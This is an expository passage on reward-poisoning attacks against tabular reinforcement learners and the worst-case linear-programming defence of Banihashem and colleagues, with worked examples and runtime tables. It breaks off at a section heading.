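# Defending a reinforcement learner whose rewards may have been poisoned toward a target policy

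## How a reward-poisoning attack installs a target policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner works out how to act by trying to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to each action in each situation. In a reward-poisoning attack, an attacker changes some of these numbers before learning starts, so the learner ends up with the wrong behaviour even though it works correctly. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the changes so that one particular behaviour, the target policy, earns more reward than any other.

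Reward poisoning happens during training. It changes the learner's rule for choosing actions, and the learner keeps the new rule after the attacker has gone. In a test-time attack, someone tampers with what a trained system perceives, for instance by altering pixels on a game screen, without changing the system's rule.

A defender can try to find and repair the altered rewards, assume a cap on how much the attacker could change, or use a learning algorithm that tolerates some corruption. A less obvious defence is to leave the rewards as they are, work out which original rewards the attacker could have started from, and pick the policy whose worst result across those candidates is best. Whether this works depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the changes, and above all on the attacker trying to change as little as possible.

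### States, policies and scores

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions. At each step the learner is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, where $P$ is the transition model. The distribution $\sigma$ gives the probability of starting in each state. In a grid world, a small maze that researchers use as a test bed, the state is the learner's cell, the actions are the four directions, and the transition model can include the chance of slipping into the wrong cell.

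A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. A deterministic policy names one action for each state; a stochastic policy gives each action a probability $\pi(a|s)$. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and since the process never ends, a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting: a reward that arrives one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The score of a policy is its expected discounted return multiplied by $(1-\gamma)$:

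$$\rho^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights on the steps add up to one, so a score is a weighted average of reward per step. A policy that earns 5 at every step has a score of 5, whatever $\gamma$ is.

Now use the same weights to count visits instead of rewards. The occupancy measure $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares also add up to one, and regrouping the sum above by state-action pair gives

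$$\rho^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a}\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \langle\psi^{\pi},R\rangle .$$

A policy's score is the average reward of the state-action pairs, weighted by the share of discounted time the policy spends on each. For example, a policy that spends 70% of its discounted time on a pair with reward 2 and 30% on a pair with reward −1 has a score of 1.1. Nearly everything in the attack and the defence relies on this identity. The shares, called the policy's occupancy measure, depend only on the policy and the transitions. An attacker who changes only rewards therefore leaves every policy's occupancy measure unchanged and can calculate in advance how each change will affect each score.

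### Who knows what

The defender receives the poisoned reward $\hat R$, but its performance is measured under the true reward $R$. Each policy $\pi$ has a true score $\rho^\pi$ under $R$ and a poisoned score $\hat\rho^\pi$ under $\hat R$. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a deterministic target policy, $\pi_\dagger$.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who knows the whole environment, including the true rewards $R$ and the transition model $P$. The attacker alters only the rewards, with no limit on the size of the changes, and finishes before the defender plans. The defender receives the poisoned reward table $\hat R$ and the correct $P$, and can plan offline with both. The defender does not know $R$ or the margin by which the attacker intended the target policy to beat the others. The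 defender is not told the target policy either, but can find it with an ordinary planning algorithm because it is the only optimal policy under $\hat R$. An unpoisoned table would also have an optimal policy, so planning alone cannot show whether the rewards were poisoned.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge looks pessimistic, but it also helps a defender reason backwards from $\hat R$. An attacker who misjudged $R$ would solve the wrong problem, and the resulting $\hat R$ would fit the defender's model of the attack less well.

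### The cheapest change that makes the target policy win

The attacker wants the smallest edit that does the job:

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R - R\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho^{\pi_\dagger}\ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\pi}+\epsilon_\dagger\ \text{ for every deterministic } \pi\neq\pi_\dagger .$$

Here $\lVert \hat R - R\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two reward tables, the square root of the summed squared changes. Other measures of the size of the change are possible, and the choice matters a good deal to a defender. The attack margin $\epsilon_\dagger>0$ is the amount by which the target policy must outscore every other deterministic policy under the poisoned reward. Stochastic policies need no separate constraints, since their scores are weighted averages of the scores of deterministic policies.

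The formulation goes back to *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which attacks a learner that estimates its environment from a fixed batch of data. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) puts the margin on scores, for learners that maximise long-run average reward. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), extends the analysis to discounted reward and to attackers who alter rewards and transitions together.

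Ma and colleagues introduced the margin because, if the attacker required only that the target policy be strictly best, there would be no smallest successful edit, since any edit that worked could be made slightly smaller. A larger margin requires a larger edit, but it also helps the attacker against a learner that improves by trial and error and settles for nearly optimal behaviour. For learners that keep their total shortfall in average reward low, Rakhsha and colleagues bounded the expected share of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy, and this bound is inversely proportional to the margin.

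Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the attack with a single state and seven actions, $a_1$ to $a_7$. With one state, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities, and the score of a deterministic policy is the reward of its action. The true reward is 10 for $a_1$, 9 for $a_7$, 3 for $a_4$, and less than 7 for each of the other four. The attacker wants the learner to choose $a_4$, with a margin of 1.

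One way is to raise $a_4$ to 11, at a cost of 8. Another is to leave $a_4$ at 3 and push $a_1$ and $a_7$ down to 2, which costs $\sqrt{8^2+7^2}\approx 10.6$, or more if any of the remaining actions pays above 2. The cheapest attack does some of each, because squaring makes one large change more expensive than several moderate ones. Suppose the attacker brings $a_1$ and $a_7$ down to a common level $x$. The level is common because, if one of them sat lower than the other, the attacker could undo part of that cut and still succeed. The target action then needs to pay exactly $x+1$, and the squared cost is

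$$(x-10)^2+(x-9)^2+(x+1-3)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3x = 10+9+2$, so $x=7$.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| $a_4$ (target) | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| $a_7$ | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The cost is $\sqrt{9+25+4}\approx 6.2$. The attacker does not need to change the other four actions, which already trail the target by more than 1. An undefended learner chooses $a_4$ because the table lists its reward as 8, but its true reward is 3, while that of $a_1$ is 10. The learner's regret, which is the true score of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy, is 7.

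Both actions that the attacker pushed down now fall below the target by exactly the margin. A defender can start reasoning backwards from this tie.

### Many states: why one-step deviations are enough

In the one-state example, the attacker had to make six rival policies worse than the target. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, because a policy makes a separate choice in each state, which gives $|A|^{|S|}$ combinations. The grid world in the experiments of Banihashem and colleagues has only 18 states and 4 actions, but the target policy there has more than 68 billion deterministic rivals, too many to write down a constraint for each.

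A one-step deviation, usually written $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$, is a policy that follows the target policy everywhere except in one state $s$, where it takes some other action $a$. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ of them, or 54 in the grid world. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if the target policy beats every one-step deviation by at least $\epsilon_\dagger$, it beats every other deterministic policy by at least $\epsilon_\dagger$, so only the one-step deviations need to be checked.

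The proof needs one more quantity. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Write $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ for the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. A standard identity then expresses the difference between any two policies' scores as

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big].$$

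Each bracket measures how much worse it is to take the action of $\pi'$ in state $s$ and then follow $\pi$, and its weight is the time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$. For a one-step deviation, all the brackets but one are zero. Since the target policy beats each such deviation, every other action in every state must have a lower Q-value than the target's action. Applying the identity with any other policy as $\pi'$ then shows that the target policy is the unique best policy.

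This shows that the target policy wins, but not by how much. Suppose a rival differs from the target policy in five states. Because the target policy is strictly better, the same identity with the roles swapped implies that in at least one of those states, the target's action has a higher Q-value under the rival policy than the rival's own action. Switching the rival to the target's action only in that state gives a policy that scores at least as high and differs from the target policy in four states. Repeating this until one difference remains gives a one-step deviation that scores at least as high as the original rival. By assumption, the target policy beats that deviation by $\epsilon_\dagger$, so it beats the original rival by at least as much.

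This reduction makes the attack easy to compute. The attacker works out the occupancy measures in advance and writes each constraint as $\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}},\hat R\rangle\ge\epsilon_\dagger$, which is linear in the unknown $\hat R$. Minimising a Euclidean distance under linear constraints is a convex problem with a single solution. Banihashem and colleagues measured an average running time of 0.13 seconds on an ordinary laptop for an environment with 100 states and two actions.

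### Why every policy must visit every state

The theory assumes an ergodic environment, where every policy spends some share of its time in every state. Without this assumption, the attack can be impossible. Suppose the target policy never reaches some state $s$. A policy that differs from it only in $s$ never reaches $s$ either, so the two have the same occupancy measure and get the same score under any reward table. No edit to the rewards can then give the target policy a positive margin over the other.

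With ergodicity the attacker can always succeed, and there is a simple recipe. Leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions alone. For every other pair $(s,a)$, lower the reward until the matching deviation trails by $\epsilon_\dagger$. Cutting $R(s,a)$ by $\delta$ lowers the deviation's score by $\delta$ times the share of time the deviation spends in $s$, and it affects neither the target policy nor any other one-step deviation. The cut required is

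$$\frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon_\dagger}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}$$

wherever this is positive. Rakhsha and colleagues used the recipe to put an upper bound on the attacker's cost. In the seven-action example it is the clumsy option that cost at least 10.6, so it is not what a cheapest-change attacker would do. The denominator is worth a look all the same. If the deviation spends only 1% of its discounted time in a state, a margin of 0.1 in score requires a gap of 10 in Q-value there. Rarely visited states make the attack expensive.

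Those large reward changes come from placing the margin on scores. Ma and colleagues placed it on Q-values in each state, so they could install any target policy without assuming ergodicity. One of their examples has two states, where staying gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0. A learner that always stays never sees the other state, so the environment is not ergodic. To make the learner always move, with a Q-value margin of 1, an attacker only has to swap the two rewards in each state. When Banihashem and colleagues used a grid world from the same paper, they first had to make it ergodic by giving each action a 10% chance of sending the learner to a random state instead.

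An attacker has to change the rewards more to install a worse target policy. Ma and colleagues bounded the size of the change above and below by multiples of the target policy's shortfall against the best policy plus the margin. In one of their mazes, with two exits worth 1 and 2 and a penalty of 1 per step, the best route leads to the nearer exit. Redirecting the learner to the farther exit took a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. In another maze, a different detour took a change of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. Both mazes have only a handful of cells, so these ratios are no guide to larger environments. An attacker who can change the rewards without limit can install even a ruinous policy.

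Banihashem and colleagues attacked a four-state chain with a margin of 0.1. The learner moves left or right, and each move succeeds 90% of the time. Under the true reward, the best policy scores 0.34 and the target policy scores −0.42. Under the poisoned reward, the target policy scores 0.11 and the formerly best policy scores −0.03. A learner that trusts the poisoned reward therefore picks the target policy, whose true score is −0.42.

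## The true rewards that fit the evidence, and the best policy against all of them

The defender in that chain sees only the poisoned table $\hat R$, but knows that the attacker produced it by solving a known optimisation problem. Banihashem and colleagues therefore first work out every true reward that would have led the attacker to exactly this $\hat R$, which they call the consistent set, and then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Worst-case planning is an old technique in robust optimisation, but there the modeller usually supplies the set, whereas here the defender computes it from the poisoned table.

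The derivation below assumes that the defender knows the attack margin $\epsilon_\dagger$ and knows that the attacker minimised Euclidean distance. If the defender knows only an upper limit on the margin, the method needs a small change.

### Running the attack backwards

For each one-step deviation, define the direction

$$d_{s,a}=\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}.$$

Each entry of $d_{s,a}$ is the extra share of discounted time that the deviation spends on a state-action pair, compared with the target policy. The dot product $\langle d_{s,a},\hat R\rangle$ is the deviation's poisoned score minus the target's, so the attacker's problem becomes

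$$\min_{\hat R}\ \tfrac12\lVert\hat R-R\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle d_{s,a},\hat R\rangle\le-\epsilon_\dagger\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi_\dagger(s).$$

Halving and squaring the distance changes the units of the cost but not the solution. For a problem like this one, with a convex objective and linear constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are an exact test of whether a candidate $\hat R$ is the solution. They attach a multiplier $\lambda(s,a)$ to each constraint, which measures how hard that constraint pushes the solution away from $R$. A table $\hat R$ solves the attacker's problem if and only if some set of multipliers meets all four of these conditions:

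- The pushes account for the whole change: $\hat R-R+\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,d_{s,a}=0$.
- Every deviation trails the target policy by at least $\epsilon_\dagger$ under $\hat R$.
- No multiplier is negative, because a constraint can only push the solution one way.
- A multiplier is zero unless its deviation trails by exactly $\epsilon_\dagger$. A constraint with room to spare does not push at all.

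An attacker uses these conditions with $R$ fixed and $\hat R$ unknown. The defender has $\hat R$ and wants $R$, so the same conditions have to work in the other direction. The margin condition already holds, since the attacker produced $\hat R$. By the last condition, only the binding pairs can have a positive multiplier; these are the pairs $(s,a)$ in $\Theta$, whose deviations trail the target by exactly the margin. Solving the first condition for $R$ and writing $\alpha_{s,a}$ for the multipliers that remain gives the consistent set:

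$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,d_{s,a},\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0 .$$

Every table of this form would have led the attacker to the observed $\hat R$, and no other table would.

Each reward table can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The tables under which the target policy wins by the margin form a region with flat walls, one for each one-step deviation. The attacker moves from $R$ to the nearest point of this region. If that point lies on a single wall, $R$ lies straight out from it, at right angles to the wall. If the point lies where several walls meet, $R$ lies in the wedge between their perpendiculars. The defender can see the point and the walls, and so knows the possible directions to $R$, but not how far the attacker moved.

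In the seven-action example, where the poisoned rewards are 7 for $a_1$, 8 for the target action $a_4$ and 7 for $a_7$, the margin is 1 and the binding actions are $a_1$ and $a_7$. With a single state, the direction for $a_1$ has $+1$ at $a_1$, $-1$ at $a_4$ and zero elsewhere, and the direction for $a_7$ has the same form. The candidates for the three altered rewards, in the order $a_1$, $a_4$, $a_7$, are

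$$R=(7+\alpha_1,\ \ 8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7,\ \ 7+\alpha_7),\qquad \alpha_1,\alpha_7\ge 0.$$

The true rewards, $(10,3,9)$, correspond to $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_7=2$. Setting both to zero gives $\hat R$, the case where nobody changed the rewards. Setting $\alpha_1=100$ and $\alpha_7=0$ gives $(107,-92,7)$, which looks absurd but fits just as well, because an attacker starting there would cut the reward of $a_1$ by 100 and raise that of $a_4$ by 100, again producing $\hat R$.

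### What the poisoned table still reveals

The consistent set is infinite but has few dimensions, because only one number per binding pair is unknown, instead of all $|S||A|$ rewards. The entries of $d_{s,a}$ show which rewards remain uncertain.

If a state-action pair is neither binding nor one of the target policy's own actions, neither the target policy nor any binding deviation ever takes that action in that state. The pair's entry in every binding direction is therefore zero, so its true reward equals its listed reward.

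For a binding pair $(s,a)$, only the pair's own binding direction has a nonzero entry at $(s,a)$. That entry is the share of time the deviation spends in $s$, which is positive. So the true reward of a binding pair is at least the listed one, which means the attacker never raises the reward of a rival action.

The direction of the attacker's change is harder to predict for the target policy's own actions. In state $s$, the deviation no longer takes the target's action, so that action's entry is negative, and the attacker had a reason to raise its reward. In other states, the sign depends on whether the deviation visits them more or less often than the target policy does. If it visits them more often, the attacker gains by lowering the reward there, even though the target policy collects that reward too.

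The attack also leaves the sum of all the rewards in the table unchanged, because each occupancy measure sums to one and the entries of every $d_{s,a}$ therefore sum to zero. In the example, the three altered rewards add up to 22 both before and after the attack. If a defender knew the true total, a mismatch with the poisoned total would mean that the attack was not of the assumed kind, but a match would prove very little, since an untouched table would also match.

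### A policy's worst case takes one of two values

The defender now wants the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R}\ \rho^\pi\quad\text{with } R \text{ ranging over the consistent set.}$$

This looks like a hard problem, because the inner minimum runs over infinitely many reward tables and the outer maximum over infinitely many policies. The inner minimum turns out to be trivial. Take the dot product of any candidate $R$ with the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$:

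$$\rho^\pi=\hat\rho^\pi+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle .$$

The policy's true score is its poisoned score plus a correction for each binding pair. Call $\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle$ the alignment of the policy with that pair. Written out, it is $\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}},\psi^\pi\rangle-\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\psi^\pi\rangle$, so it is positive when the policy's visits overlap more with those of the deviation than with those of the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the lowest true score over the consistent set is

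$$\min_R\rho^\pi=\begin{cases}\hat\rho^\pi&\text{if the alignment with every binding pair is at least }0,\\[2pt]-\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose first that no alignment is negative. Each $\alpha_{s,a}$ is also at least zero, so every correction is at least zero and the true score cannot be lower than the poisoned score. The two scores are equal when every $\alpha_{s,a}$ is zero, which is possible because $\hat R$ is itself a candidate for the true rewards. The minimum true score is therefore $\hat\rho^\pi$.

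If one alignment is negative, we can choose a large $\alpha$ for that pair and set every other $\alpha$ to zero. The resulting reward function is still in the consistent set, and the policy's true score under it is $\hat\rho^\pi$ minus a positive multiple of the chosen $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large, the score has no lower bound.

In the seven-action example, let $p_1$, $p_4$ and $p_7$ be the probabilities of playing $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$. The alignments are $p_1-p_4$ and $p_7-p_4$. Always playing the target action has an alignment of $-1$ with both binding pairs, so it has no guarantee. Always playing $a_1$ has alignments 1 and 0, so it is safe, with a worst case of 7. A coin flip between $a_1$ and $a_4$ has a poisoned score of 7.5, but its alignment $p_7-p_4$ is $-0.5$. In a candidate where the attacker pushed $a_7$ down a long way, the target action has a very low true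 reward, and the coin flip plays that action half the time.

Real rewards have limits, so no real penalty is infinite, but in this example even a small finite penalty leads to the same policy. Suppose the defender knows that neither $\alpha_1$ nor $\alpha_7$ exceeds some cap $c$. Always playing $a_4$ then has a worst case of $8-2c$, and the coin flip has a worst case of $7.5-0.5c$. Playing the three actions equally has alignments of zero, so it scores $22/3$ under every candidate. This is better than both of the other worst cases whenever $c$ is above $1/3$. The cap would therefore make a difference only if the defender knew that the attacker had cut each rival by less than a third of a point.

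The target policy can also pass the test. Suppose there are two states, and the target policy spends 70% of its discounted time in the first and 30% in the second. The only binding deviation departs from it in the second state and spends 92% and 8%. The target policy's alignment is then positive, at $0.92\times0.7-(0.7^2+0.3^2)=0.064$. The deviation returns the learner to the first state faster, so the attacker's smallest sufficient change to the rewards includes cutting the reward that both policies collect there, which hurts the deviation more. The target policy's poisoned score is therefore below its true score for every candidate except $\hat R$, so it passes the test. Since it also has the highest poisoned score of all policies, the defence recommends it, and the defended learner behaves as the attacker wanted. The guarantee still holds, because it covers the learner's score and not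 whether its policy differs from the target.

### From infinitely many candidates to a linear program

The two-case result lets the defender find the best policy without searching the consistent set. Any policy with a negative alignment has a worst-case score of minus infinity, so the defender can discard it. Every other policy's worst-case score is its poisoned score. The defender should therefore choose the policy with the highest poisoned score among those whose alignments are all at least zero.

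Policies are awkward variables for this problem. If the defender changes the action probabilities in one state, the time spent in every other state changes too, so a score is not a linear function of the probabilities. It is linear in the occupancy measure, and so are the alignments. The defender can search over occupancy measures instead, provided there is a way to tell which tables of numbers are the occupancy measure of some policy. The test is a balance of flows. For every state $s$,

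$$\sum_a\psi(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{u,b}\psi(u,b)\,P(u,b,s)+(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s),$$

and no entry is negative. The left side is the share of time in $s$. The right side is the share that flows in from every state $u$ (including $s$ itself) through each action $b$, plus the share that comes from starting in $s$. Every table that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of a policy, and every policy's occupancy measure satisfies them. The defence is then a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

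$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to the flow equations, }\psi\ge0,\text{ and }\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle\ge0\text{ for every }(s,a)\in\Theta .$$

Without the last group of constraints, this is an ordinary planning problem whose solution is the target policy. Each alignment constraint rules out some of the possible occupancy measures.

Given the solution $\psi_{\max}$, the defender recovers the policy by dividing, within each state, the time spent on an action by the time spent in the state:

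$$\pi_D(a|s)=\frac{\psi_{\max}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\psi_{\max}(s,a')} .$$

Ergodicity keeps the denominator above zero.

The program always has a solution. In the preprint of the same work, Banihashem and colleagues show this with a policy that never takes the target policy's action in any state, which exists whenever there are at least two actions. The two policies share no state-action pairs, so the subtracted half of each alignment is zero. The other half is a sum of products of time shares, so it cannot be negative. Avoiding the target policy's action in every state is therefore always safe, but it can be suboptimal. In the seven-action example, the best such policy guarantees 7, while the optimum is $22/3$.

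The solution comes with a certificate:

$$\rho^{\pi_D}\ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\pi_D}.$$

The worst-case defence policy's true score is at least its poisoned score, which the defender can calculate before acting. An undefended learner can also calculate the poisoned score of the target policy it adopts, but that policy's true score may be much lower.

No policy has a better guarantee over the consistent set than the one the linear program finds. Since $\hat R$ is always in that set, a policy's worst-case score never exceeds its poisoned score. The linear program finds the policy with the highest poisoned score among those whose poisoned score is also a lower bound on their score under every reward in the set. The guarantee also holds if the rewards were not poisoned, because then $R=\hat R$. It can fail if the attacker did not solve the assumed problem, since the true reward may then lie outside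 the set.

### The steps, and how long they take

The whole defence, for a known margin, runs as follows:

1. Plan with $\hat R$ and the transition model. The unique best policy is the target policy $\pi_\dagger$.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of $\pi_\dagger$ and of each of its $|S|(|A|-1)$ one-step deviations.
3. Use these to compute how far each deviation trails the target policy under $\hat R$, and list the binding pairs, for which the gap equals $\epsilon_\dagger$.
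4. Solve the linear program.
5. Divide within each state to obtain $\pi_D$, and report the optimal value of the program as the certificate.

A computer solves the attack to finite precision, so a binding pair's gap may not exactly equal the margin. Banihashem and colleagues' solver works to a precision of $10^{-5}$, so they count a pair as binding if its gap is within $10^{-4}$ of the margin. Missing a binding pair drops a constraint, and the certificate no longer holds for candidates that involve that pair. Wrongly including a pair lowers performance somewhat but leaves the certificate valid.

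The linear program takes the most computation. Computing each occupancy measure means solving $|S|$ linear equations in $|S|$ unknowns, which takes at most about $|S|^3$ operations, so computing all of them takes at most about $|S|^4|A|$. The linear program has $|S||A|$ variables, and Banihashem and colleagues give a worst-case bound of order $|S|^4|A|^4$ for the whole procedure. The grid world requires 55 occupancy measures and a linear program with 72 variables.

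Measured times are much milder than the bound. Banihashem and colleagues lengthened the four-state chain by adding states in the middle and averaged ten runs at each size, on a laptop with a 2.4 GHz processor and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| States | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s |
| 50 | 0.04 s | 0.56 s |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.83 s |

Going from 50 to 100 states made the defence take a little over three times as long, whereas fourth-power scaling would make it take 16 times as long. The defence is slower than the attack, although the two problems are about the same size, partly because the defender must first find the target policy and the binding pairs, while the attacker already knows the target. The defence is computationally feasible wherever an attack of this kind is. But these environments are small, with two actions and a separate table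 row for each state. Neither the attack nor the defence, as formulated here, applies to a learner that represents its environment with a neural network.

### When actions do not affect what comes next

In some problems the learner's action earns a reward but does not affect the next state. A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor is close to this, if the choice does not change who arrives next. In such problems every policy spends the same share of time $\mu(s)$ in each state, and the linear program has a closed-form solution.

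For a binding pair $(s,a)$, the only nonzero entries of the direction $d_{s,a}$ are now $+\mu(s)$ at the action $a$ and $-\mu(s)$ at the target's action in the same state. The alignment constraint reduces to $\pi(a|s)\ge\pi(\pi_\dagger(s)|s)$, so the learner must take each binding action at least as often as the target's action. No constraint links one state to another, so the defender can solve the problem separately for each state.

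Within a state, the best policy plays only the target's action and the binding actions, all with equal probability. If a policy put some probability on any other action, spreading that probability evenly over this group would keep every constraint satisfied and raise the poisoned score, because the other action trails the target's action by more than the binding ones do. If a policy played some binding action more often than the target's action, spreading the excess evenly over the group would also satisfy the constraints and raise the score, because the target's action has the highest poisoned reward. In a state with no binding actions, the best policy follows the target policy.

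In the seven-action example, the group is $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$, and the policy plays each a third of the time. Its poisoned score is $(7+8+7)/3=22/3\approx7.33$, and its true score is $(10+3+9)/3=22/3$. The scores are equal because, in each state, the attacker added to the target's action the total it took from the binding actions. This left the sum over the group unchanged, so a policy that gives every member equal weight earns the same before and after the attack. By comparison, a learner that trusts the poisoned rewards always plays $a_4$ and has a true score of 3.

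The equality holds in every environment of this kind. It makes the guarantee easy to interpret, but it also means that the defence never earns more than the guarantee here. If the attacker did a lot of damage, the candidates include some in which $a_1$ has a very high reward, and the equal mixture earns no more in those than in the others.

### The four-state chain

When actions do affect the next state, equal mixing can fail badly, as it does in the four-state chain from the end of the attack discussion. The states are $s_0$ to $s_3$, the learner starts in $s_0$, and the discount factor is 0.99. A failed move puts the learner in one of the other three states at random. The true reward depends only on the state: $-2.5$ in $s_0$, $0.5$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $-0.5$ in $s_3$. The best policy goes right from $s_0$ and $s_1$ and left from $s_2$ and $s_3$, which keeps the learner mostly in the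 two good states. The target policy always goes right and spends 79% of its discounted time in $s_3$.

To install it, the cheapest attack changes four of the eight rewards:

| State and action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, right | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| $s_2$, left | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| $s_2$, right | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| $s_3$, right | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The first row shows a cut to the reward for going right in $s_1$, which is one of the target policy's own actions. The only binding pair is going left in $s_2$. The policy that deviates from the target by going left there passes through $s_1$ far more often than the target policy does, so the cut hurts it more. The eight rewards sum to −4, as they did before the attack.

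With one binding pair, a single number $\alpha$ describes all the candidate rewards, and its true value is about 1.23. The table compares four policies, and its alignment column shows how much each policy's true score changes when $\alpha$ rises by one.

| Policy | Poisoned score | Alignment | Lowest true score over the candidates | Score under the actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: always right | 0.11 | −0.43 | no lower limit | −0.42 |
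| Target, but left in $s_2$ | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Truly best policy | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
| Worst-case defence | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Banihashem and colleagues report the scores of the target, the best policy and the defence, and the remaining entries follow from the chain's rewards and transitions. They told the defender only that the margin was at most 0.2, which here leads to the same policy as knowing it was 0.1.

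The defence policy goes right everywhere except in $s_2$, where it goes left 94% of the time and right 6%. An equal mixture in $s_2$ would do badly, because a learner that goes right there half the time soon reaches $s_3$ and, since it keeps going right from there, mostly stays. Its visits would be a blend of 79% of the target policy's and 21% of the deviation's, with an alignment of −0.32 and a true score of about −0.31. Going left 94% of the time changes the blend to about 20% target policy and 80% deviation, where the alignment is zero. The linear program maximizes the poisoned score, which is higher for the target policy, so its solution gives that policy as much weight as possible without making the alignment negative.

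The defence does much better than the undefended learner, but the table shows a drawback of planning for the worst case. A simpler policy, which follows the target except that it goes left in $s_2$, scores 0.14 under the actual rewards. The defence does not choose it because it guarantees a score of only 0.01, while the chosen policy guarantees 0.03.

Whether that was the wrong choice depends on $\alpha$. The defence policy scores 0.03 whatever $\alpha$ is. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.19, meaning the attacker changed little or nothing, the target policy scores higher than the defence and the deviation scores lower. Above 0.19 the order reverses. The defender in this model does not assume that either side of 0.19 is more likely, so it hedges exactly between the two.

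In practice, a defender might well have some idea of the true rewards. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that such knowledge could rule out some candidates, though they do not develop a method for using it. In the chain, suppose the defender knows that the true reward for going right in $s_3$ is not positive. The poisoned reward for that action is 0.19, and each unit of $\alpha$ lowers the candidate reward by 0.56, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.34. Over the remaining candidates, the truly best policy's guaranteed score rises from −0.03 to 0.07, more than twice the defence policy's guarantee.

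## How much performance the defender gives up

In the four-state chain, the worst-case defence policy earns exactly its certified 0.03, while the best policy would have earned 0.34. Whether the defence did well depends on what the defender cares about. The linear program maximises the lowest true score the policy could have over the consistent set. A defender may also care about regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy, or about the performance lost by defending when nobody altered the rewards. The program controls neither of these directly.

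### A guaranteed score does not limit regret

In the seven-action example, the defence mixes $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ equally and scores $22/3$ under every candidate reward vector $(7+\alpha_1,\ 8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7,\ 7+\alpha_7)$ for those actions. Under the true rewards, with $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_7=2$, the best action has reward 10 and the regret is 2.67. If $\alpha_1$ were 100 and $\alpha_7$ zero, the best action would have reward 107 and the regret would be 99.67. The certificate is the same in both cases. It guarantees the learner a minimum score, but regret also depends on the best policy's score, which has no upper limit over the consistent set.

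No other policy avoids the problem. Let $p_1$, $p_4$ and $p_7$ be the probabilities of the three actions, set $\alpha_7$ to zero and let $\alpha_1$ grow. Once $\alpha_1$ is above one half, $a_1$ is the best action, and the policy's regret is

$$\alpha_1\,(1-p_1+p_4)+\text{a constant}.$$

The bracket is zero only if the policy always plays $a_1$, so the regret of every other policy grows without limit. If $\alpha_7$ grows instead, the same argument shows that regret grows without limit for every policy except always playing $a_7$. No policy can always play $a_1$ and also always play $a_7$, so every policy's largest regret over the consistent set is infinite.

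This happens because two actions in the same state are binding. If only $a_1$ were binding, always playing $a_1$ would have a regret of at most 1, the attack margin. The chain also has only one binding pair, and its policy with the highest alignment has bounded regret. As $\alpha$ grows, this policy's score rises at least as fast as any other's, so its regret is largest at $\alpha=0$ and is at most $0.11-(-0.03)=0.14$ under any candidate. In the chain, it also happens to be the truly best policy. The worst-case defence has a regret of 0.31 under the actual rewards, and for large $\alpha$ its regret grows by 0.30 for each unit of $\alpha$.

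### Regret compared with the undefended learner's

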